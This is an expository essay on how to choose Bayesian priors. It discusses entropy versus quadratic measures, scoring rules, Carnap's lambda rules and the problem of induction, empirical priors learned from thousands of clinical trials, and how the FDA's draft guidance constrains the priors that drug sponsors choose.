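One piece of evidence might raise the probability of a hypothesis from 0.0001 to 0.1001, and another from 0.4 to 0.5. The first must be about 1,100 times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, and the second only 1.5 times. Someone trying to learn the truth has clearly learned more from the first, and the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities reflects this. But if an action is worth A when the hypothesis is true and B when it is false, both pieces of evidence change its expected value by 0.1 × (A − B), so only the difference between the probabilities matters to someone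 choosing an action.

To get from evidence to priors, Vassend borrows Bernardo's device of imagining endless data that finally reveal the truth. If hypothesis i is true, its probability rises from pᵢ to 1. The change is −log pᵢ on the logarithmic measure and 1 − pᵢ on the difference measure. Since hypothesis i has probability pᵢ of being the true one, the expected changes are

−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ and Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = 1 − Σ pᵢ².

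The larger the expected change, the less opinionated the prior. The logarithmic formula is Shannon's entropy, which Jaynes maximised. The quadratic one is known to ecologists as Simpson's index of diversity. Both have their highest and lowest values at the same distributions, but they can rank the distributions in between differently. For three hypotheses, the probabilities 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15 are less opinionated than 0.5, 0.5 and 0 by entropy (0.82 against 0.69), but more opinionated by the quadratic measure (0.465 against 0.5).

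### A loaded die

Vassend applies both measures to an example of Jaynes's. Someone has rolled a six-sided die many times and reveals only that the average was 5. The problem is to assign probabilities to the next roll.

Under the maximum entropy rule, each face is about 1.88 times as probable as the one before. Maximising 1 − Σ pᵢ² under the same constraint requires −2pᵢ − μ − λi = 0 for every face i with a positive probability, so those probabilities lie on a straight line. A line through all six faces with the required average would give face 1 a probability of about −0.05, which is impossible. Setting face 1 to zero and solving again gives face 2 a probability of exactly zero.

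| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest entropy | 0.021 | 0.039 | 0.072 | 0.136 | 0.255 | 0.478 |
| Largest 1 − Σp² | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Jaynes rejected the quadratic measure because it can give probability 0 to hypotheses that the information does not logically exclude. Lindley, in *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, also suggests that zero probabilities are in a sense unreasonable. An average of 5, for example, does not exclude a 2, because a die that lands on 2 a quarter of the time and on 6 otherwise has that average. An analyst who gives 2 a prior probability of 0 can never learn from seeing a 2.

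Vassend replies that zero probabilities are dangerous only when the goal is to find the truth. A *betting probability* reflects the odds one would accept on a hypothesis being true, and a *predictive probability* reflects how much one trusts its predictions. One can trust the predictions of a hypothesis known to be false, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. Offering a bet on the faces of the die changes the goal to finding the true face, so the odds should then come from entropy.

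I doubt that the two can be kept apart in this way when money follows closely from the hypotheses.

 

Suppose a game pays $5 when the die shows 3 or more and costs $100 when it shows 1 or 2. The quadratic probabilities give 1 and 2 no chance, so under them the player expects to gain $5 a roll. Under the entropy probabilities, the chance of a 1 or 2 is 0.059, and the player expects to lose $1.20 a roll. Vassend could classify the game as a bet on the faces. But a farmer who uses pressure to decide when to harvest also gains or loses money depending on which pressure hypothesis is true, and the farmer's case is supposed to call for predictive probabilities.

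A better defence of the quadratic distribution is that it has the smallest worst-case expected penalty under the quadratic rule, as the entropy distribution does under the logarithmic rule. If the average really is 5, the quadratic distribution's expected quadratic penalty is at most 0.70, whatever the die's true probabilities are. The entropy distribution's can reach 0.81, which happens if the die always lands on 5. Under the logarithmic rule, the entropy distribution's expected penalty is 1.37 for every die that averages 5, while the quadratic distribution's is infinite for any die that can land on 1 or 2.

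This defence should appeal to a pragmatist, but it applies only to someone with no further opinion about dice. An analyst who has handled loaded dice and knows which kinds are common will calculate one set of probabilities for the next roll. Because both scoring rules are strictly proper, that analyst expects to do best by reporting those probabilities under either rule, so the goal affects the prior only when the analyst's knowledge doesn't settle it.

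### A coin, or a drug

For a coin of unknown bias, Vassend reports that the logarithmic measure leads to Jeffreys' prior and the difference measure to the flat prior. The same mathematics applies to the drug's response rate, so after seven responses in ten the truth-seeker's estimate would be 0.682 and the decision maker's 0.667. Someone with both goals should keep both priors and update each for its own use. Vassend concludes that objective Bayesians must give up the claim that information determines a single rational prior, or restate it to say that information and a goal together determine the prior.

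Vassend omits the proof for the flat prior, and the result does not follow from the definition that worked for the die. With a finite list of hypotheses, enough evidence raises the true one to probability 1, so the end point is the same for every prior. With a continuous rate, the posterior density at the true value grows without limit, and it grows faster near 0 and 1, where the same amount of data estimates the rate more precisely. If this growth is counted, a prior confined to rates between 0 and 0.2 comes out as less opinionated than the flat prior on the difference measure after a few hundred patients. The flat prior comes out as the least opinionated only if one leaves the growth out and minimises the integral of the squared density. That calculation depends on the scale, since repeating it for p² gives a flat prior on p². The goal of making decisions therefore does not determine a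 prior until someone has also chosen a scale.

Keeping two priors also conflicts with coherence. Suppose someone will eventually discover the response rate and settle bets on it. The analyst prices those bets with Jeffreys' prior, which makes a ticket paying $100 if the next patient responds worth $68.18. But the analyst forecasts the next patient with the flat prior, and so would sell the ticket for $66.67. An opponent could buy it and sell the analyst an equivalent package of bets on the rate and conditional bets on the patient, gaining about $1.50 whatever happened. The loss is small, but the original argument for using probabilities was that they prevent such losses.

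### Attitudes to epistemic risk

A subjectivist who has a view about the drug should state it, since nobody is obliged to be as unopinionated as possible. Vassend's argument applies only to subjectivists who want their priors to go no further than the public evidence. In *A Theory of Epistemic Risk*, Babic treats this wish as an attitude to the risk of inaccuracy.

Under the quadratic rule for a single claim, a probability of 0.8 receives a penalty of 0.04 if the claim is true and 0.64 if it is false. A probability of 0.5 receives 0.25 either way, so it carries no risk. Babic measures the risk of any other probability by the area between the two penalty curves, from the risk-free point to that probability. For 0.8 the area is 0.09. Babic proves that for strictly proper rules this risk and a generalised form of entropy add up to a constant, so the prior with the most entropy is also the one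 with the least risk.

The risk-free point need not be 0.5. Babic considers a rule with a penalty of (1 − p)³ if the claim is true and (p²/2)(3 − 2p) if it is false. The penalty for being certain that a true claim is false is 1, compared with 0.5 for being certain that a false claim is true. The penalty is the same whether the claim is true or false at p = 0.42, so a cautious person with no information would give the claim a probability of 0.42 and its negation 0.58. Babic thinks practical concerns can justify such a rule, as when a weather forecaster cares more about missing a tornado than about raising a false alarm.

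Jaynes's principle therefore combines a commitment to take as little risk as possible with a commitment to treat errors in every direction alike. Babic makes the same point about the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who defends equal probabilities because they minimise the worst possible inaccuracy. Pettigrew's argument uses the quadratic rule, which already treats errors in both directions alike. If people may reasonably differ about either commitment, they may reasonably start from different priors with the same evidence.

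Oddly, though, a forecaster who dreads missing a tornado ends up giving it a probability below one half. The explanation comes from a theorem by the statistician Mark Schervish, which Levinstein (2017) uses in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* to connect accuracy with action. In one of Levinstein's examples, a person loses 1 by carrying an umbrella in the rain, 2 by carrying it on a dry day, 4 by getting caught in the rain without it, and nothing by leaving it at home on a dry day. Carrying it is better when the probability of rain exceeds 2/5, so forecasts of 0.41 and 0.99 lead to the same action and are equally good for this decision.

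People seldom know in advance which decisions a forecast will serve. Let m(q) be the weight of decisions with threshold q, which combines how likely one is to face them with how much is at stake. If the event happens, a forecast of x causes a loss at every threshold above x. If it does not happen, the forecast causes a loss at every threshold below x. Adding these up gives the penalties

The loss from forecasting probability x is ∫ from x to 1 of (1 − q) m(q) dq if the event happens, and ∫ from 0 to x of q m(q) dq if it does not.

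A constant weight of 2 gives (1 − x)² and x², the quadratic rule. A weight of 1/(q(1 − q)), which emphasises thresholds near 0 and 1, gives the logarithmic rule. Babic's asymmetric rule comes from the weight 3(1 − q), which emphasises low thresholds. This weight already accounts for the forecaster's fear of tornadoes, because people with low thresholds take shelter on a small probability. With a forecast of 0.5, they would shelter in most of the cases that matter, and the larger expected loss would come from false alarms. Lowering the forecast to 0.42 balances the expected losses from false alarms and missed tornadoes. Raising the probability because tornadoes are terrible would count the danger twice.

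Levinstein's result also undermines the idea that the logarithmic rule is for truth and the quadratic rule is for action, since each rule suits some mixture of decisions. For a homeowner considering fire insurance, a probability of 0.01 is very different from 0.0001, so the logarithmic rule suits that decision better than the quadratic one. Philosophers who want a measure of accuracy that is independent of action have not agreed on one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes some arguments that single out the quadratic rule and others that allow a class of strictly proper rules.

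Under any strictly proper scoring rule, a person who already has a probability expects to score best by keeping it. The purpose of the analysis changes how much an error matters, and so how much effort a prior deserves. The homeowner should work hard to distinguish a probability of 0.01 from 0.0001, while someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella need not.

### Stakes and the choice of question

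Some epistemologists think that practical stakes affect what a person knows or may rationally believe, an idea called *pragmatic encroachment*. In *The Context-Sensitivity of Rationality and Knowledge*, Kim (2012) extends this idea to degrees of belief, arguing that for each decision people construct a new set of beliefs and preferences to deliberate with, because their goal determines which possibilities are relevant.

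In the drug trial, the purpose of the analysis could change the prior without any wishful thinking. A company deciding whether to continue development may need only one response rate. A clinic with mostly elderly patients needs a rate for each age group, together with a prior on how much the groups differ. The priors differ because the company and the clinic have different questions. Lindley accepts this much, writing that a full account of the "large world" is impossible and that the small world an analyst uses instead often distorts. But he regards the small world as an approximation, whereas Kim denies that anyone could have a coherent standard covering everything they might care about.

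The purpose can also determine whether an analysis needs a prior at all. *Philosophy of Bayesian statistics* (2012) discusses an estimated difference of 8% in a setting where the prior information is much stronger than the data. Reporting the 8% with a confidence interval is fine if the only goal is to summarise the data, but a researcher who wants to generalise to the population also needs a prior.

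None of these routes lets the stakes alone change a probability. Suppose two clinics have the same evidence about the drug, but one treats a fatal illness and the other a mild one. They may reasonably require different probabilities before prescribing it. If they also gave different probabilities to the same response rate, neither could use the other's posterior without first removing the effect of the other's purposes. Where their knowledge is too vague to distinguish the flat prior from Jeffreys', each clinic may choose whichever suits its decisions, and the two priors give estimates that differ by 0.015 after ten patients. A clinic that knows earlier drugs failed, however, has a reason to prefer the sceptical prior whatever illness it treats.

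## Can usefulness justify a prior without assuming another one?

The main philosophical objection to choosing priors for their usefulness is that people need expectations about the world to have any reason to think a prior will work, and those expectations are already something very like a prior. For example, a clinic that prefers a sceptical prior because earlier drugs failed expects the next drug to resemble them. A pragmatist who defends that prior as useful relies on the same expectation, because a useful prior must perform well on future patients.

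The objection goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who argued that nobody can justify reasoning from past cases to future ones. Logic alone does not rule out a future that differs from the past, and anyone who defends such reasoning by its past success is already relying on it.

### The best rule depends on the unknown rate

Carnap's λ rules, which he published in a book in 1952, make the objection exact. With k categories instead of two, and n_j of the first n observations in category j, they estimate the probability of that category as

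(n_j + λ/k)/(n + λ).

Setting λ = 0 makes the estimate equal to the observed frequency, a method philosophers call the straight rule, while a very large λ keeps the estimate near 1/k whatever the data. For a coin or a drug trial with two possible outcomes, choosing λ means choosing a Beta(λ/2, λ/2) prior.

Carnap took a practical view of the choice. According to French's (2015) thesis on his work, *Philosophy as Conceptual Engineering*, Carnap compared a rule to a saw or a car, which its owner may exchange for a better one. Someone choosing a rule could consider how well it had predicted, how easy it was to calculate with, and even how elegant it was.

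To compare the rules, suppose the true probability of category j is p_j and the observations are independent. The estimate for category j is then off by λ(1/k − p_j)/(n + λ) on average, and its variance is n p_j(1 − p_j)/(n + λ)². The expected squared error is the variance plus the square of the average error. Adding this up over the categories gives

total squared error = [n(1 − Σp²) + λ²(Σp² − 1/k)]/(n + λ)².

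The first term in the brackets comes from chance variation in the sample, and the second from pulling the estimates towards 1/k. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives λ(Σp² − 1/k)(n + λ) = n(1 − Σp²) + λ²(Σp² − 1/k), and the terms in λ² cancel. The best value is therefore

λ = (1 − Σp²)/(Σp² − 1/k).

The sample size has dropped out, so the best λ depends only on the true probabilities. It is large when the categories are nearly equal and close to zero when almost everything falls into one of them. (Carnap averaged the error over the categories instead of adding it up, which halves the figures for a coin and leaves the best λ unchanged.)

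The table gives the total squared error after ten tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p.

| λ | Error if p = 0.7 | Error if p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.042 | 0.018 |
| 0.56 (best for p = 0.9) | 0.038 | 0.017 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.021 |
| 3.16 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
| 5.25 (best for p = 0.7) | 0.028 | 0.046 |

The best rule for a coin with p = 0.7 is the worst in the table for a coin with p = 0.9. An analyst who wants the most useful λ must already know roughly what p is, but the rule is meant to estimate p.

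French explains why Carnap thought that trying the rules out and keeping the one that predicts best could not settle which to use. Past predictions bear on future ones only for someone who already has a rule for learning from past cases. Carnap therefore compared rules only within fully described imaginary worlds, and accepted that he could not judge this way how any of them would do in the actual world.

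Using each prior to assess the candidate rules does not help either, because each rule comes out best under its own prior. The expected value of Σp² under a Beta(λ/2, λ/2) prior is (λ + 2)/(2λ + 2), and putting this into the formula for the best rule returns the same λ. Under the flat prior, the rule with λ = 2 has an expected error of 0.028 after ten observations, and the sceptic's rule, with λ = 20, has an expected error of 0.078. Under the sceptical prior, the sceptic's rule has an expected error of 0.016 and the flat prior's rule 0.034. Each analyst therefore expects the other's rule to have at least twice the error of their own.

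The philosopher David Lewis hoped that self-assessment could still narrow the choice of rule. Lewis (1971), in *Immodest Inductive Methods*, calls a rule immodest if, by its own estimates, it is at least as accurate as any rival, and argues that it would be unreasonable to adopt any other kind. Under his assumptions exactly one value of λ gives an immodest rule, but sometimes that value is 0. Lewis thought nobody could reasonably adopt it. It gives the straight rule, which puts the response rate at 100% after one response from one patient. He concluded that the assumptions, including the measure of accuracy, should be reconsidered. A published reply, *Lewis on Immodest Inductive Models*, describes the choice of a rule as the main unsolved problem of Carnap's programme.

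### Guarantees that need no prior

A few results hold whatever the world is like. Carnap proved that the expected error falls steadily as λ rises from 0 to its best value, so any λ in that range beats the straight rule, which sets λ = 0. An analyst who knows only that p lies between 0.001 and 0.999 can work out that the best λ is at least 0.004, and can therefore be certain that λ = 0.004 has a smaller expected error than the straight rule. Carnap considered this a serious objection to statisticians' preference for unbiased estimates, because the straight rule is the only unbiased one in his family. The guarantee makes little practical difference, however. With ten patients and a true rate of 0.7, it reduces the expected error by less than a tenth of 1%.

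Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, defended the straight rule on pragmatic grounds. If the frequency of responses approaches a limit in the long run, a person who keeps projecting the observed frequency will eventually get as close to that limit as they like. If there is no limit, no method could find one. This argument assumes nothing about the world. *On the Justification of Deduction and Induction* (2017) favors Reichenbach's approach over Carnap's and argues that people can justify induction without circularity as a means to a particular end.

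The goal in Reichenbach's argument is to find the limit, and every rule with a fixed λ also achieves it. After 10,000 patients, the estimate with λ = 20 differs from the observed frequency by at most 0.001. The argument is sound, but it gives no reason to choose one λ over another for a trial of ten patients.

Another way out is to choose the rule whose worst case is least bad. Collecting the terms in Σp² turns the error formula into

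total squared error = [n − λ²/k + (λ² − n)Σp²]/(n + λ)².

If λ = √n, the unknown probabilities drop out of the error formula, and the error is (1 − 1/k)/(1 + √n)² whatever their values. For a coin and ten tosses, λ is 3.16 and the error is 0.029, as in the table. A smaller λ does worst when the coin is fair, and a larger λ does worst when the coin always lands the same way. In both cases the worst error exceeds 0.029. No rule outside Carnap's family has a smaller worst-case error either, because its average error under the Beta(√n/2, √n/2) prior would then be smaller than that of the posterior mean, which already has the smallest possible average error.

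This escapes the circle, but it makes the prior depend on the sample size. For a trial of ten patients the prior is Beta(1.58, 1.58), with a standard deviation of 0.25, and for a trial of 1,000 it is Beta(15.8, 15.8), with a standard deviation of 0.09. As when Jeffreys' prior changed with the stopping rule, the analyst knows the same things about the drug either way, so these priors cannot both describe that knowledge. A company that extended its trial from ten patients to twenty would have to change its prior halfway through.

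Protecting against the worst case also reduces accuracy at other rates. With ten patients, the worst-case rule beats the flat prior's rule if the true rate is between about 0.24 and 0.76. With 1,000 patients, it does so only between 0.38 and 0.62, and for a drug with a rate of 0.9 its error is 2.6 times that of the flat prior's rule. An analyst who thinks most drugs either clearly work or clearly fail would be giving up accuracy at the rates they expect to gain it at rates they do not.

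The worst case also depends on the loss. Suppose the analyst considers errors more serious when the rate is near 0 or 1 and divides the squared error by p(1 − p). The straight rule's error for a coin is 2p(1 − p)/n, so after the division it is 2/n for every coin, and λ = 0 now gives the smallest worst-case error. This choice requires no assumption about p, but the analyst must still decide which errors matter most and how cautious to be.

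Minimizing worst-case loss can even mean ignoring new information. In *When Ignorance is Bliss*, Grünwald and Halpern imagine a doctor who must decide whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis and who learns the patient's neighbourhood. The doctor knows how common each disease is, but not how either is related to the neighbourhood. They prove that the doctor has the smallest worst-case loss if she ignores the neighbourhood.

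Grünwald and Halpern then compare ignoring the address with using a flat prior on the unknown relation between disease and neighbourhood. Put in the doctor's terms, their test case has two equally common diseases and two neighbourhoods, and the neighbourhood makes no difference to which disease a patient has. Mistaking tuberculosis for flu carries a loss of 1.4, and the opposite mistake a loss of 1. A doctor who ignores the address always treats for tuberculosis and has an average loss of 0.5. A doctor who uses the flat prior has the records of four earlier patients, and chance patterns in those records sometimes lead to a diagnosis of flu. Grünwald and Halpern put this doctor's average loss about 14% higher. (An exact count gives 11%, since 72 of the 256 equally likely sets of records lead to flu.) Jeffreys' prior has the same weakness. Both priors give probability zero to disease and neighbourhood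 being exactly independent, and Grünwald and Halpern suggest a prior that gives this possibility probability one half.

If the neighbourhood instead determines the disease, the doctor with the flat prior is always right after the same four patients, while the one who ignores the address is wrong half the time. If these were the only two possibilities, the flat prior would be more useful when the chance of a perfect link is above about 10%, but the doctor needs a prior to judge whether it is.

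### Intuition and evolution

In *Inductive logic and inductive intuition* (1968), Carnap argued that justifying induction has to rely on people's intuitions about which inductive inferences are sound. He thought the same was true of deduction, because nobody could argue a person with no sense of valid reasoning into accepting a rule of logic without using such rules in the argument. According to French, Carnap had given up the idea that induction needs a non-circular justification by 1957.

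Intuition does support some broad requirements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes two that Carnap imposed on starting probabilities. Every complete description of the world must have a probability above zero, so that no logical possibility is ruled out in advance. Swapping the names of individuals must also leave the probabilities unchanged, a condition close to de Finetti's exchangeability. Most people would also reject both ends of Carnap's family of priors, λ = 0 because a single case is enough to produce certainty about the next, and infinite λ because observations never change the predictions.

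This leaves all the values of λ in between. It is hard to believe anyone has an intuition favouring λ = 2 over λ = 20 for drugs in general, and if two people had opposite intuitions, Carnap's answer gives no way to decide between them. Ramsey raised the same difficulty about Keynes's logical relations. French compares Carnap's later attitude to what the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing, or settling for a good enough solution when the best one is out of reach. That attitude is reasonable, but judging what is good enough still requires some expectation about the world.

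Human intuitions might deserve some trust because evolution shaped them. Animals with badly wrong expectations about food, weather or predators left fewer descendants, so the ways of learning that survive are ones that worked in this world, though they did not have to work in every possible one. On this view, nobody derived their basic expectations from a principle, and it is a mistake to demand that they do.

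The account is plausible as history, but natural selection rewards predictions that lead to successful action, whether or not the beliefs behind them are true. People who avoided marshes because they blamed malaria on bad air were safer than people who did not, though their theory was false. Selection could therefore produce good expectations about falling rocks and poor ones about the causes of disease. Our ancestors' survival never depended on predicting the response rates of cancer drugs, and Sarma and Kay found that trained analysts, who share the same evolutionary history, choose very different priors for the same experiment. The account also assumes that ways of learning that suited past environments will suit future ones, which is Hume's point. It can explain how people came by their expectations and reassure those who already trust them, but it gives no independent reason for that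 trust.

Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher who founded pragmatism, would not have been troubled by the lack of a guarantee for all possible worlds. In a passage reprinted in *Happy Birthday C. S. Peirce*, he dismisses as idle any attempt to count the possible universes in which some regularity holds. He cares how often a form of inference leads people to correct conclusions "in this universe", and anyone who agrees with him should find that out by counting.

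### Priors learned from thousands of trials

Such a count is possible for clinical trials, because investigators have run tens of thousands of them and reported the results in a similar form. In *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020) took 23,747 randomised trials from the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews. For each trial, they recorded the estimated effect of the treatment on the main outcome and the standard error of that estimate.

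Nobody knows the true effects in these trials, but we can estimate their distribution. Let z be the estimate divided by its standard error, and let the signal-to-noise ratio be the true effect divided by the same standard error. Then z equals the signal-to-noise ratio plus random error with a variance of 1. The spread of z across trials therefore combines the spread of the ratios with a known amount of noise, which we can subtract. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn described the z values as a mixture of four normal distributions centred on zero. The narrowest had a standard deviation of 1.19, so its variance was 1.42. Subtracting 1 leaves 0.42, which gives the corresponding ratios a standard deviation of about 0.64. Doing the same for the other three components gives a complete prior, estimated from so many trials that its sampling error hardly matters.

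Under this prior, an estimate that only just reaches statistical significance is typically 1.7 times the true effect. If a trial finds that a drug lowers blood pressure by 10 units more than a placebo does, with a standard error of 5.1, the prior shrinks the estimate to about 6.3 units. *Bayesians moving from defense to offense* (2023), a post on Gelman's blog, quotes in its headline the remark that it is "kind of irresponsible" not to use the information in all those earlier trials.

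Van Zwet, Wiȩcek and Gelman (2025), in *Meta-analysis with a single study*, tested a prior of this kind. They built an artificial copy of 18,368 trials from 1,635 meta-analyses (analyses that combine several trials of the same treatment), in which they knew every true effect. They then analysed each artificial trial alone, both in the usual way and with the prior. The prior reduced the typical error in the estimated effect from 0.38 to 0.29 standard deviations of the outcome, the gain expected from making every trial about 71% larger. Among statistically significant trials, the usual 95% intervals contained the true effect 90% of the time, compared with 95% for the intervals that used the prior.

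An artificial database could exaggerate the prior's advantage, since the same model generated both. Van Zwet, Wiȩcek and Gelman therefore checked the prior on the real trials. They set one trial aside, averaged the other trials of the same treatment, and measured how far the two competing estimates from the single trial fell from that average. The average has errors too, but they come from different patients and add the same amount to both mean squared errors. Subtracting one mean squared error from the other removes that amount, so an analyst can measure how useful the prior is here without knowing any true effect. The prior's advantage in mean squared error for a treatment's average effect was 0.19 in the real data, compared with 0.16 in the artificial copy.

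The prior gives better estimates when the true effect is small and worse ones when it is large, just as a large λ helps with some coins and hurts with others. But the database contains evidence that Carnap's analyst lacked about how common small and large effects are.

The method is also used outside medicine. When a company runs online experiments, the changes it selects for launch tend to be ones whose effects it has overestimated. To correct for this, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, learn priors from past experiments at Meta. They adjust the amount of shrinkage to the characteristics of each experiment, which protects the estimates when the shared prior is wrong, and report less bias and more reliable intervals than existing methods.

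### Which past cases count

A prior learned from past trials is useful for a new trial only if the new trial is like them. Van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues (2023) state this condition in *A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials*. Before seeing the results, the analyst must have no reason to expect the new trial's statistical properties to differ from those of a trial drawn at random from the database of past trials. This is again an assumption of exchangeability, applied to trials instead of patients.

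An analyst nearly always knows something that sets a trial apart, such as the disease, the sponsor or the type of drug. *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* (2020) applies the same method to 178 comparisons of a treatment with a placebo in phase 3 trials, the large late-stage trials that companies usually run only after a drug has shown promise. Effects in this group are larger relative to the noise, so the prior shrinks estimates less. It reduces the 10-unit drop in blood pressure to 8.7 units, whereas the prior based on all the Cochrane trials reduces it to 6.3. A phase 3 trial of a blood pressure drug belongs to both groups. The narrower group seems more relevant, but it contains far fewer trials, and the analyst could narrow it further to trials of blood pressure drugs, or of that one class of drug, until hardly any were left.

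Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn expected many statisticians to reject the idea that a trial is exchangeable with tens of thousands of others, and they offered their method as an addition to other analyses. In a note to *A Blizzard of Power Puzzles Replicate in Meta-Research* (2026), on her blog, the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo mocks researchers who imagine a superpopulation of treatments and then regard the one in hand as a random draw from it. The database may also be missing unpublished trials. *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (2025) finds signs of limited publication bias in it. If the missing trials mostly found small effects, the estimated prior is too wide and shrinks estimates too little.

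Hume's problem of induction still applies to the pragmatist, because the claim that a prior will be useful depends on the assumption that future trials will resemble past ones. But this assumption is narrow, and analysts can check it as new trials arrive. Anyone who treats seven responses in ten patients as evidence about the eleventh makes the same kind of assumption, as does a formal Bayesian who says that earlier failures support a sceptical prior. Hume's objection therefore does not favour one account of priors over another, though it does defeat the stronger claim that usefulness could justify a prior to someone with no expectations at all.

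### How well experts' expectations hold up

Without a database, the analyst must rely on people's judgement, and the evidence on how reliable that judgement is for treatment effects is indirect. Investigators seldom write down a probability distribution for an effect before a trial, but they do choose a sample size based on an effect that the trial should be able to detect. Most aim for a power of 80% or 90%, which is the chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is that large. This requires an effect of about 2.8 or 3.2 standard errors.

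Van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues estimate that the median power to detect the true effect is 13% across 23,551 trials, and that 12% of the trials reach 80% power. In the earlier analysis, the median size of the true effect is 0.84 standard errors. If the trials enrolled as many patients as planned, a typical treatment achieved between a quarter and a third of the effect assumed in planning.

This may be something milder than gross overconfidence. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn point out that the effect in a sample-size calculation is one that doctors would consider worth having, and investigators need not believe that the treatment will achieve it. Some trials also recruit too few patients, or find that patients vary more than expected. But the 2023 paper notes that investigators have clear incentives to be optimistic when they design a study. An analyst who needs a prior should therefore ask the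 experts separately what effect they expect, with the precautions that elicitation methods provide, rather than simply centre the prior on the effect in the trial's protocol.

Judgement by people who have studied many trials can do much better. Gelman and Yao arrived at their prior for noisy studies by thinking about how researchers plan them. It gives a probability of 0.76 that an effect is positive when the estimate is one standard error above zero, and 0.92 when it is two. The prior that van Zwet, Schwab and Senn estimated from the Cochrane trials gives 0.76 and 0.93. The agreement is impressive, but it is not a blind test, because Gelman was working with van Zwet on similar data at about the same time.

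## What if the people who must accept the result have different interests?

A prior estimated from thousands of past trials is useful to anyone who wants accurate estimates, but the people who act on a trial's results often want other things too. A company wants its drug approved, while a regulator wants to keep drugs that don't work off the market. A patient with no other treatment may want a drug that only probably works. If usefulness justifies a prior, each of them can argue for a different one.

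### One trial under three priors

Suppose a trial compares a new drug with a placebo and counts deaths. The hazard ratio is the death rate at any moment among patients on the drug, divided by the rate among patients on the placebo. A ratio below 1 favours the drug. Statisticians usually work with its logarithm, because estimates of the logarithm are close to normally distributed. In this trial, the estimated log hazard ratio x is −0.30, a hazard ratio of 0.74, with a standard error s of 0.15. The regulator approves the drug if the probability of benefit (a true log hazard ratio below zero) exceeds 0.975.

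As in Kass's example, a normal prior gives a normal posterior. If the prior has mean m and standard deviation τ, the posterior has mean w × x + (1 − w) × m and standard deviation s√w, where w = τ²/(τ² + s²) is the weight on the data.

With a flat prior, w is 1, zero is two standard deviations from the posterior mean, and the probability of benefit is 0.977. A sceptical prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2 reduces w to 0.64, which moves the posterior mean to −0.192 and lowers the probability to 0.945. An enthusiastic prior with mean −0.30 and the same standard deviation leaves the posterior mean at −0.30 but narrows the posterior, which raises the probability to 0.994. The regulator approves the drug under the flat and enthusiastic priors and refuses it under the sceptical one.

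Neither informative prior is outlandish. The sceptic allows a 7% chance that the drug is at least as good as the trial suggests, and the enthusiast allows a 7% chance that it does harm. With two equal groups, the variance of an estimated log hazard ratio is about 4 divided by the number of deaths, which implies that the trial recorded about 178 deaths and that each informative prior is equivalent to another 100. The sceptic's imaginary deaths are split equally between the groups, and the enthusiast's are mostly in the placebo group.

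| Prior | Probability of benefit | Estimated hazard ratio needed for approval | Chance of approving a useless drug | Chance of approving a drug with a true ratio of 0.74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.977 | 0.75 | 2.5% | 52% |
| Sceptical | 0.945 | 0.69 | 0.7% | 33% |
| Enthusiastic | 0.994 | 0.82 | 9.3% | 75% |

The last two columns show why the parties would disagree. Compared with the flat prior, the enthusiastic prior raises the chance of approving a good drug from 52% to 75%, which suits the company and many patients. But it also nearly quadruples the chance of approving a useless one.

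Lindley's separation of probability from utility could resolve part of this dispute. A threshold of 0.975 is right if approving a useless drug is 39 times as bad as refusing a good one. Someone dying of the disease might reasonably set the ratio at 10, which lowers the threshold to 0.91, low enough for the drug to pass even under the sceptical prior. People can argue openly about that ratio, which they cannot do when a preference is hidden in the prior. But the separation works only if the parties can agree on a probability, and the company and the regulator may sincerely disagree about that too.

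### What the FDA asks of companies

The FDA announced its draft guidance on Bayesian methods on 12 January 2026, and comments were due by 13 March (BioPharm International, 2026). The guidance was still a draft in June, according to *FDA's Draft Guidance On Bayesian Methods* (2026) in the trade newsletter Clinical Leader. Even a final version would not bind companies, since FDA guidance documents are recommendations.

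The FDA wants companies to specify the whole prior in the trial's protocol and justify it there. A prior that borrows information from outside the trial needs the most justification. The company should search for all the relevant evidence under rules fixed beforehand, include any that suggests the drug does not work, and explain why it left any source out. It should also show that the earlier patients, treatments and outcomes resemble those in the new trial. The FDA adds that it can help to choose the borrowing method before anyone on the project knows the results of the earlier studies. The company still has an interest in the result, but these steps make it harder to choose a prior that gives the answer it wants.

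A second safeguard is to give less weight to evidence borrowed from earlier studies. The FDA's example is a drug for children that has already worked in adults. If the adult results entered the prior at full weight, they would often meet the standard for success on their own, and the children's results could hardly change the conclusion. Companies therefore usually need a prior centred near the adult result but wider than the adult data alone would give.

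Suppose the enthusiastic prior came from an earlier trial, and the analyst counts each earlier patient as half a patient. This doubles the prior's variance and lowers the chance of approving a useless drug from 9.3% to 4.9%. The discount is the same whatever the new trial finds, whereas with a mixture prior the weight on the earlier trial depends on the new result. If the mixture starts with half its weight on the earlier trial and half on a vague normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a new estimate of −0.30 raises the weight on the earlier trial to 81%, and an estimate of +0.30, which indicates harm, lowers it to 19%. The FDA notes that such methods protect against a misleading prior but give the company more settings to choose and defend.

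The third safeguard is to set the approval threshold by simulation. For some trials, the FDA lets companies choose the threshold so that a useless drug wins approval at most 2.5% of the time. In the example, the threshold rises to 0.993 for the enthusiastic prior and falls to 0.942 for the sceptical one. Both rules then approve the drug in exactly the same trials as the flat prior does at 0.975, so the prior no longer affects the decision. The FDA therefore suggests this calibration mainly for trials that use Bayesian methods to manage a complicated design, or that have no relevant prior information.

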